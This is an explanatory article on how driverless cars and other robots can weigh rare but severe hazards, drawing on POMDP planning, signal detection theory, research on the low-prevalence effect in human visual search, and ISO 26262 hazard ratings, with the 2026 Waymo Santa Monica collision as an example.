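# How robots should allocate attention to rare but severe hazards

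## Why rare, severe hazards are hard to attend to

Robots that move among people, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and household machines, are rarely in danger of hurting anyone. A hazard, meaning a condition or event that can lead to harm if the robot does not respond in time, may appear once in many thousands of scenes. The most severe hazards, those that do the most harm if the robot fails to avoid them, are often among the rarest. No robot can examine everything around it with equal care, so its designers have to decide how much effort it should devote to events it will hardly ever encounter. Roboticists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of that decision.

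When a car or delivery robot passes a parked van, a child might run out from behind it. On nearly every pass there is no child, and a robot that crept past every van would deliver very little, but one that never slowed down would eventually hit somebody.

A similar case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a 9-year-old who got out of a car queuing near a school and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but struck the child, who reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car's system detected the child as soon as the child emerged and braked to under 6 mph before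 contact. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy.

In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, asked whether the car had shown appropriate caution before the collision, given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison does not settle that question because it concerns how well a driver would have reacted in the same situation, and a careful driver might already have been approaching the queue more slowly.

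### Where a robot spends attention

Roboticists can measure attention as the share of sensing, computing or planning effort that a robot gives to one object, place or possible future. The robot can direct its sensing by turning or zooming a camera, or by moving sideways for a better view. Its onboard computer may then have to analyse part of an image in full detail and process the rest less thoroughly. The robot also gives attention to the possible futures its planner examines before choosing an action.

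In Santa Monica, sharper sensors and faster image analysis could have done little while the Suburban blocked the view. Until the child emerged, the main reason to slow down would have been the possibility of a hidden child, which the planner would have had to take into account.

Planners that reason about unseen things often use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the robot never knows the true state of the world for certain. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it cannot observe directly. In the notation of *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026), Bayes' rule updates the belief like this:

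b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right gives the probability of each new state s′, based on the states s the robot thought possible and how the world tends to change when the robot takes action a. The first factor multiplies that probability by how likely the observation o, which the robot has just received, would be in state s′. Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. If a ball rolls out from behind the van, the robot's belief that a child is there rises steeply, because balls roll out far more often when a child is there to drop them.

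Looking ahead takes more computation than the update, because every action can lead to several observations, each of which allows several further actions. With three actions and ten possible observations per step, a planner looking eight steps ahead faces 30⁸ histories, about 656 billion. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, credits solvers that sample the possibilities with making such planning practical for many robots. *DESPOT* (2016) introduced one such solver. It draws a fixed number of scenarios, each a string of random numbers that determines the outcome of every chance event in advance, and searches only the histories that occur under them. With 500 scenarios, the planner in this example would search at most about 3.3 million histories.

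A planner that samples only a few hundred possible futures to save computation will usually miss rare hazards. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one of every 100,000 futures. A sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including the child. When it doesn't, the planner chooses its speed as though nobody could be behind the van.

### Attention, belief and the weight of a loss

One remedy is to sample the child more often, but the robot might then treat every street as full of running children. Statisticians have a way to avoid this. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, uses it to explain how people think about disasters.

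One of their examples is a choice, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, that carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000,000, while every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. The expected value of taking the risk is about −1,000, so a sensible rider declines. But a rider who imagines outcomes only as often as they occur would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of including the disaster at least once. A rider who imagines a realistic number of rides will almost certainly miss the disaster and judge the risk acceptable.

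Importance sampling solves the problem by drawing some cases more often than they occur, then correcting for this by weighting each case by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. Suppose every safe ride is worth 1 and the simulator draws the disaster half the time. Each disaster then gets a weight of about 0.000002 and each safe ride a weight of about 2. If ten draws split five and five, their weighted average is −999, which is the right answer. The chance that ten draws miss the disaster is under one in a thousand. Half is also the best share in this example, because the variance-minimising rule that Lieder and colleagues use draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average, and those products are always equal for a gamble with two outcomes.

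Attention, belief and the weight given to a loss are easy to confuse. Here, half of the simulations went to the disaster (attention), its probability stayed at one in a million (belief), and its value of −1,000,000,000 reflected a judgment about how bad it would be (weight). A robot that speeds past the van may never have considered a child, which extra simulation can fix. But extra simulation won't help if the robot assigned too low a probability to a child being there, or if its designers set the penalty for hitting one too low.

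The attention people give an event seems to affect how common they think it is. Lieder and colleagues found that the more extreme an event seemed to people, the more they overestimated how often it happens. A robot can avoid this bias if its software keeps track of the importance weights. That takes some care, because the common version of importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, is somewhat biased with few draws.

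### Misses, false alarms and when to act

The robot must eventually use its evidence to decide whether to report a hazard. In signal detection theory, which developed around problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise, a miss is a failure to report a hazard that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that is absent. The robot is correct when it reports a real hazard or stays silent when there is none.

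Errors happen because hazards and harmless things can look alike. A plastic bag blowing out from behind a van may, for an instant, resemble a small child. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells the two apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a hazard. When the evidence from hazards and from harmless scenes follows two bell curves of equal width, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard measure of sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of hazards reported, F is the share of harmless scenes that raise an alarm, and z converts each share into a distance along the bell curve.

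A detector that catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.33 + 3.09, or about 5.4. Lowering its criterion without changing its sensitivity could raise the detection rate to 99.9%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 1%. Only better sensitivity, from a clearer view or a better model, reduces misses and false alarms at the same time.

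Where the criterion should sit depends partly on what the errors cost. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that traditional signal detection research typically ignores uncertainty about the value of outcomes, and the simple rule below ignores it too, by treating each cost as a known, fixed number. From here on, let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the hazard is present, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot acts, it pays F whenever there was no hazard, an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If it carries on, it pays M whenever there was one, an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

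p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as braking hard for no reason, the robot should brake whenever the probability that a child is in its path exceeds 1 in 10,001, so it should brake even when it is 99.9% sure that nobody is there.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version for machine classifiers, where the cost of an error is the difference between the costs of the wrong and right decisions in the same situation. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that it knows is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost more than refusing a legitimate one.

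Even a correct response usually does some harm. Braking for a real child, for example, still jolts the passengers. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, counts this harm for every response, needed or not. The threshold for responding is then the harm done by responding divided by the harm it prevents. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that holds only for noises right at the threshold, because the animal will also run from louder noises that are more likely to mean a lion. For the robot at the van, the two formulas give almost the same threshold, 1 in 10,000 with Nesse's and 1 in 10,001 with the earlier one.

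### Why most alarms are false

The threshold applies to the probability of a hazard after the robot has looked, which depends heavily on prevalence, the share of situations in which the hazard is present. Suppose a child is about to run out in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and the robot uses the detector described above. In ten million scenes, the detector catches 99 of the 100 real hazards. It also raises false alarms in 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless scenes, or about 10,000 times, so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold.

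An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 is still worth braking for, because it raises the probability of a child from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, a hundred times the threshold for braking. The results below show what happens across the ten million scenes when the criterion shifts but the costs and sensitivity stay the same.

| What the robot does | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
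| Never brakes | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Brakes on a strict alarm (catches 95.5%, false-alarm rate 0.01%) | 4.5 | 1,000 | 46,000 |
| Brakes on the original alarm (99%, 0.1%) | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Brakes on a lax alarm (99.9%, 1%) | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Brakes in every scene | 0 | 9,999,900 | about 10,000,000 |

In this example, the robot should brake even though most of its alarms are false, because doing so causes a fiftieth of the harm of never braking. Braking everywhere would save every child but cause ten times as much harm as never braking. The robot should demand stronger evidence when a hazard is rarer and accept weaker evidence when a miss is more harmful. Here the odds against a child being present are about 100,000 to 1, and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Dividing the first figure by the second gives ten, so the robot should brake on any evidence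 at least ten times likelier with a child there than without. An error in either figure changes this threshold by the same factor, and both figures are hard to estimate for a rare event.

At the same invented rates, a robot that passes 1,000 such scenes a day would brake unnecessarily about once a day, meet a real hazard about every hundred days, and miss one about every 27 years. A fleet of 3,067, which is NHTSA's estimate of how many vehicles had the driving system involved in Santa Monica, would miss one about every three days.

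Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because crashes are rare, even a sensitive alarm will mostly sound when no crash is coming, and that drivers dislike false warnings. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants who received some false alarms ignored the warning cues whether overall reliability was high or low. Results from earlier simulator studies differ on how closely compliance follows the false-alarm rate. A driverless car has no driver to become impatient with false alarms, but needless stops are still bad for its passengers, its owner and the traffic behind it.

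Those costs may also add up, which the threshold formula leaves out because it treats each decision as the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that burns energy at every step, regains it only by feeding, and must build up a reserve before it can breed. As predators became more common, the best policy was to flee less readily, because each flight used up reserves and left the same danger to face later. This is the reverse of the standard prediction. The result probably applies only in part to rare road hazards. Predators in the main model were present 5% to 20% of the time, and once the model included a background risk of death, the standard prediction returned at the low end of that range. Even so, F need not stay fixed. It may be higher for the tenth needless stop on a delivery than for the first, and a robot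 that responds fully to every faint possibility can freeze, barely moving because every available action looks too risky.

People who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them over a long watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement, which *Beyond detection rate* analyses. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). A robot does not tire, but what it detects depends on its designers' lists of what to look for and the frequencies in its training data. Elkan noted that when every class but one is rare, a standard learning program called C4.5 often labels everything as the common class.

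## How people miss and catch rare dangers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the rare targets look exactly like the common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having participants search noisy images for tools, in an imitation of airport baggage screening. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

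Professionals also miss dangers more often when they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. They missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had in daily work. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Jeremy Wolfe suggests that rarity itself might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

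Many of the dangers that matter to a robot occur far less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game whose players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so part of the gap may reflect how easy each item was to see.

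### Seeing less or reporting less

A rise in misses could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion. To find out which, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

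A stricter criterion can produce misses on the scale of the 2005 experiment without any loss of sensitivity. An imaginary observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 might miss 7% of targets and raise false alarms on 6.4% of harmless images. If the observer becomes strict enough to miss 30%, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.7%. Over 10,000 images at 1% prevalence, the change adds 23 misses and removes about 570 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. In many laboratory tasks the two errors are about equally bad for the participant, so becoming stricter is sensible. The radiologists had much more at stake but still missed more of the rare cancers.

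Feedback after every trial increased the shift in criterion by almost a full standard deviation compared with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most feedback in a low-prevalence task confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the expectation that nothing will be there next time. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

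The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and shelve weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They predict that a new study would find a shift toward strictness of between 0.10 and 3.50. They left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the published data were insufficient. The effect's direction looks reliable, but designers shouldn't treat its size as a constant, especially since most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%.

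A detector can develop the same tendency when nearly all its training scenes are harmless, a problem called class imbalance. Engineers can reset the detector's criterion by changing a number, but according to Jeremy Wolfe, people have surprisingly little voluntary control over theirs.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so they never look at some of what is in front of them. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking experiment at 10% prevalence in which participants had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. A robot that misses a hazard because it never examined it needs to allocate its attention differently, while one that examined the hazard and dismissed it needs a lower criterion or better sensitivity.

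Most of these experiments used still images, whereas a robot watches a continuous stream. Becker and colleagues had 80 participants watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes, while 113 others searched still displays. Targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of six-second periods. Participants did worse overall with the moving letters, but rarity hurt detection about equally in both conditions.

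### Rare hazards on the road

In five online experiments reported in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people missed road hazards about twice as often when the hazards were rare. Participants watched 333-millisecond clips of real dashcam footage, with visual noise before and after, and decided whether each showed a hazard that called for an immediate response to avoid a collision. In the first four experiments, each with 16 participants, everyone completed one session in which 50% of the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. The fifth experiment had 32 participants and used rates of 10% and 1%. Song and Wolfe (2024) later reanalysed the data in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*.

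Song and Wolfe tested whether people miss rare hazards even when they are as obvious as a charging moose. They used ratings from 48 other licensed drivers, who had scored the danger in every clip from 0 to 1. The table below gives two measures of the low-prevalence effect. The first is how much more dangerous a clip had to look, on that scale, before participants reported a hazard half the time. The second is the increase in the miss rate, in percentage points, for the least and most dangerous quarters of the hazards.

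| Experiment | Rise in danger needed | Extra misses, least dangerous quarter | Extra misses, most dangerous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback after every trial | 0.30 | 32 | 12 |
| 2. No feedback | 0.13 | 9 | 6 |
| 3. Feedback only after a miss | 0.23 | 25 | 4 |
| 4. Chance to correct the response before feedback | 0.28 | 37 | 6 |
| 5. Lower prevalence (10% against 1%) | 0.32 | 20 | 12 |

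In the first experiment, participants missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. This was the only experiment in which the result for that quarter remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The other four showed a difference in the same direction, but each participant saw only about 20 hazards in a 4% session, or roughly five per quarter, and even fewer at 1%. The data show that people miss even dangerous hazards more often when they are rare, but are weaker evidence of how large the effect is for the worst hazards.

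Some misses are motor errors. After hundreds of "no" responses, a person may press "no" before deciding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that such errors are easy to reduce by letting people correct their responses. In the road experiments, corrections hardly changed the overall shift, although there were half as many extra misses in the most dangerous quarter as in the first experiment. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may also have no chance to correct the mistake.

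In the fifth experiment, the researchers explained the effect to half of the participants, but they were just as prone to it as the rest. This fits a point in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, that expectations formed through experience influence a search differently from expectations based on instructions.

The effect could be stronger in real driving than in these clips because hazards are rarer on the road. Even at 1% prevalence, participants saw about ten hazards an hour, while most drivers go an hour without a collision or near-collision. But the effect could also be weaker, because drivers have a great deal to lose and often have several seconds to notice a danger developing and slow down.

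People seem to track the frequency of each kind of hazard separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes a driving-simulator experiment by Vanessa Beanland and colleagues, in which half of the 40 participants encountered many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half encountered many buses and few motorcycles. Drivers missed the rarer type of vehicle more often. If a learned detector behaves similarly, plenty of practice with hazards in general will not prepare it for a kind it has rarely encountered.

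### When the category widens instead

People sometimes judge less strictly when what they are looking for becomes rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

Feedback appears to determine which way people's criterion shifts when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lyu and colleagues in which rarity made people's judgments laxer without feedback and stricter with it. Without feedback, someone who has answered "no" many times in a row may start to doubt their idea of the target and accept borderline cases. With feedback, they learn that those answers were correct, so the doubt doesn't arise.

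Removing feedback does not always reverse the effect. In the road experiments, it only weakened the effect, and participants remained somewhat stricter when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe suggest that road scenes vary too much for the category to drift as it does with dots. Nobody could remove feedback from real driving, since a driver who brakes unnecessarily can usually see that there was no hazard.

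A robot could make either mistake, depending on how its software adjusts the criterion. If the software raises the criterion a little after every uneventful trip, it is responding to the kind of feedback that made people stricter. If it always reports a fixed share of objects, such as the most suspicious tenth in a kitchen, it will start reporting spoons once somebody puts the knives away. Engineers can avoid both mistakes by calculating the criterion from estimates of prevalence and of how serious each kind of error is, and changing it only when one of those estimates changes.

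### Attempts to make people catch more

Most attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have either failed or increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. It interrupted long stretches of ordinary searching with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback.

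Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread extra targets through the task instead of bunching them. In two of their experiments, participants searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. The researchers mixed 50 "probe" trials, each with a known target, into 150 ordinary ones. Detection on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other, with no significant increase in false alarms. The drawback was that a quarter of all trials were artificial.

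Eye tracking in the first of these experiments showed that detection improved because participants looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes, not because they inspected more items before giving up. Of the 7.6 percentage point improvement, 5.3 points came from a fall in the share of targets they never looked at. When every probe in a separate experiment contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. Feedback on the probes was not essential, so Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

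Engineers can likewise add artificial hazards to a robot's experience, but the letter experiments suggest that this may not help with hazards that look different. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted it. However, real weapons vary far more than Ts and Os, and the performance data are classified. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

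Rewarding people more for finding rare targets helps a little. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three targets under time pressure. The most common target appeared seven times as often as the rarest. For one group, finding the rarest target paid seven times as much as finding the most common, so a searcher guided by expected reward would have treated the two equally. Participants still missed the rarest target most often. The gap was smaller than in a second group that earned the same for every target, but the researchers chose to make that comparison after seeing the results, and earlier studies of reward had conflicting results.

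In a search for cancers that appeared in 4% of mammograms, Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. Participants in another experiment also heard that their false-alarm rate was about three times the normal one. Their misses did not fall significantly, and their false alarms still rose. Emphasising the task's medical importance reduced misses without a detectable increase in false alarms, but each condition had only 20 participants, none trained to read mammograms.

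The remedy that may be most useful to robot designers comes from an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, described by Becker and colleagues. Participants had to pick the item in every display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when other researchers added a second step, in which participants had to say whether the chosen item was a target. People could evidently still rank the items when targets were rare, and lost many of the targets only when they had to decide whether one was there. The method is impractical at an airport, where it would single out something in every bag. A robot can use it to direct attention, because taking a closer look at the most suspicious object in view is usually much less disruptive than stopping.

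### Wandering minds

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of why people miss rare targets. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of trials for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the 1,420 trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

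On trials with a target, minds wandered more in the low-prevalence group, and people whose minds had wandered were more likely to miss the target. Adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind wandering usually improved its predictions only a little. But Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect of prevalence to mind wandering, because some competing models performed almost as well.

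The results on trials without a target support that caution. Mind wandering came with more false alarms as well as more misses, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. The pooled experiments instead showed a stricter criterion, which reduces false alarms. The researchers also recorded mind wandering without inducing it, so another factor, such as boredom or low motivation, might have caused both the wandering and the errors.

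Robots do not daydream or tire, so designers can ignore this explanation when they build a detector. It still matters if their safety plan relies on a human backup operator, who may watch for months without seeing a failure.

### Whether threats stand out

The results for the most dangerous road hazards are surprising if evolution has equipped people to notice threats automatically. The best-known evidence for that idea comes from *Emotion Drives Attention* (2001), by Öhman, Flykt and Esteves. Participants decided whether one photograph in a grid showed a different kind of thing from the rest. They found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than the reverse, and larger grids hardly slowed their search for snakes and spiders.

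Critics pointed out that people might find snakes faster than flowers simply because snakes are animals. Tipples and colleagues (2002) found that people were also quick to pick out pleasant animals among plants. Looking for a flower among snakes may also be slower because snakes hold people's attention for longer. LoBue and DeLoache (2008) addressed the first problem by comparing snakes with frogs and caterpillars, and both adults and young children still found the snakes faster. This doesn't show whether they were responding to danger or to a snake's unusual shape.

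In most such experiments the threats were common. Zsido, Hout and colleagues made them rare in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024), which the 2026 meta-analysis includes. Across two experiments with 224 people, participants showed the usual low-prevalence effect for both snakes and rabbits, and they were slower and less accurate at finding the snakes. Designers therefore have little reason to expect a detector to notice hazards just because they are severe. A camera image often doesn't show how much harm an object can do, so someone has to build that knowledge into the system.

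Nesse's smoke-detector principle, the source of the earlier lion example, seems to predict the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast because they want to be sure it will go off for a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection has set defences such as panic and vomiting in a similar way, so they often occur when there is no danger.

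The principle describes where the criterion should be, given the costs of errors, while the search experiments measure where people actually put it. In the reward experiment, people gave frequency more weight than the payoffs justified, and radiologists may do the same. Lieder and colleagues found that people overestimate how often extreme events happen. This is compatible with the search results, because a person can overestimate how common disasters are and still fail to spot one on a screen.

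### Learning what comes before a hazard

Experienced drivers avoid many crashes by noticing early signs of trouble. A hazard perception test measures this skill by showing people film from the driver's seat and recording how they respond as a danger develops. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* describes 26 clips from Dalian, China. The hazard stays in view in some clips, as when a car ahead signals a turn, while in others something blocks it for a time, such as a van that hides the car behind it.

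Hidden hazards are harder to avoid. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, drivers collided in 18.1% of cases when the hazard was covert and in 1.9% when it was overt. Their average speeds were similar, about 46 and 44 km/h, and they braked harder for the covert hazards. They seem to have braked too late because they had no reason to slow down beforehand.

Training can help drivers anticipate hidden hazards. In Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer program from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, new drivers view a series of photographs taken along a road and mark the places they would watch. In one scenario, a truck has stopped just before a crosswalk and could be hiding a pedestrian. The program then shows the scene from above to explain what the truck conceals. When Pradhan and colleagues (2009) tested young drivers on real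 roads, trained drivers looked at the critical places 64.4% of the time, compared with 37.4% for untrained drivers.

The effect on crashes is less certain. Thomas and colleagues (2016) evaluated RAPT for NHTSA by following 5,251 newly licensed California drivers aged 16 to 18 for a year. Trained young men crashed about 24% less often than untrained young men. There was no significant difference among young women or in the group as a whole, so the result for men may be due to chance. Britain added a hazard perception test to its licensing exam in 2002, and Wells and colleagues (2008) linked it to about 11% fewer crashes of certain types during the first year of driving. They compared drivers who had and had not taken the test, without random assignment, and relied on self-reported crashes.

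RAPT teaches drivers to recognise the common situations that precede a rare hazard. Pedestrians seldom step out from behind a stopped truck, but trucks stop near crosswalks every day, and a robot can encounter thousands of them. It can learn to recognise that situation, and to slow down or move its sensors for a better view, without having seen anybody step out. The trained drivers still failed to look at the critical place about a third of the time, but a robot's software can require the check whenever the robot recognises the situation.

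## Specifying which hazards count and how much

A development team writes a specification of what the robot must watch for, such as stopped trucks that could hide people. The team normally starts by defining where and how the robot will operate, since a warehouse robot may never encounter a toddler or a hot pan. It then lists the hazards that could arise there, rates each one and sets a required response. It also needs a default for anything the list leaves out.

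Carmakers working under ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in vehicle electronics, define the system before they analyse its hazards (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, 2018). The analysis can produce long lists. A study for NHTSA of automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, combined speed, road type, driver manoeuvres and the presence of pedestrians into 48 driving situations. It found only five hazards, such as the system switching off without warning, but 1,005 factors that could contribute to them.

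### Should rarity lower the rating?

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else involved to avoid the harm. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

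A fault that stops a car from braking for pedestrians has a severity of S3. If the car is driverless, nobody can take over, so controllability is C3, as the NHTSA analysts assumed for the two highest levels of automation. The rating then depends only on exposure.

| Exposure | Driverless car (C3) | Car whose driver could normally cope (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| E4, high | D | C |
| E3, medium | C | B |
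| E2, low | B | A |
| E1, very low | A | QM |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can reproduce the table by adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10, the maximum, gives D. A one-step fall in exposure therefore cancels a one-step rise in severity.

This discount makes sense for faults that strike at random. A fault that is dangerous during only 1% of driving will occur at a dangerous moment a hundredth as often as one that is always dangerous, so engineers can tolerate it more often for the same expected harm. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) argues that the discount is too small, because a car may often be on city roads but rarely have a cruise-control fault at high speed there. The rating should account for how rarely cars travel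 at high speed on city roads, but not for how rare the fault is, because engineers use the rating to decide how rare the fault must be.

The discount works badly for equipment used only in emergencies. A smoke alarm, for example, must work reliably when there is a fire, even though fires are rare. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applied the scheme to emergency manoeuvres and got ratings of A or QM for some severe scenarios because exposure was so low. The researchers concluded that they could not use the ratings to determine their safety goals.

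Severity also stops at S3, so a crash that kills one person gets the same severity class as one that kills forty, while lower exposure can keep reducing the overall rating. Teams can make exposure look low by describing situations too narrowly. Driving past parked cars might take up 12% of a car's operating time, above the 10% threshold for E4. If a team splits it into twelve situations by weather and time of day, each takes up about 1% and none qualifies for E4. Giving the hazard the worst rating of the twelve, as the NHTSA analysts did with their situations, therefore does not restore the D rating.

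The ratings depend heavily on judgment. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that the standard leaves them to technical experts, although the German car industry association has published a catalogue of exposure classes for common situations. Aircraft makers rely less on exposure. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), their assurance levels correspond to five categories of severity, from "catastrophic" to "no effect".

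None of this justifies looking for a severe hazard less often. Exposure is an average over the vehicle's life, but a car that has turned into a school street at drop-off time is already in the rare situation. The relevant probability is then that of a child being in this scene, which the robot can compare with the braking threshold from the first section.

### When nothing is broken

A car with no faults can still hit someone because its sensors missed them or because nobody specified the right behaviour. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They search for unknown hazardous ones through analysis, simulation and road testing.

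*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a gap in a specification. An automated car must stop if a pedestrian is near the crosswalk ahead. A pedestrian instead crosses between the car and the crosswalk, too far from the crosswalk for the rule to apply, so the car keeps its speed even though every component is working correctly. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a similar gap, with no provision for jaywalkers.

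Salem and colleagues say that ISO 21448 describes how to look for performance weaknesses but doesn't refer to a method for finding gaps like this one. They suggest checking whether the intended behaviour is itself dangerous before asking what could make the car depart from it. In their example, the team would record the collision in a hazard log and rewrite the rule.

Teams also have to decide how much risk to accept. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a maximum crash rate for each class of severity, which engineers can convert into a limit on how often the car may behave dangerously when the relevant conditions arise. Suppose a team accepts one severe crash of some type per 100 million km. If a child runs out once every 100,000 km, the car may hit one child in 1,000. If a child runs out only once every 10 million km, it may hit one in ten. This method at least makes the discount for rarity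 explicit, but few people would accept hitting one child in ten if a cheap improvement were available.

### What other people might do

A car that planned for everything people could physically do would hardly move in a city, so engineers specify which behavior they consider reasonably foreseeable. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, identifies the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how fast they might travel or how hard they might brake. It leaves the values to developers and regulators.

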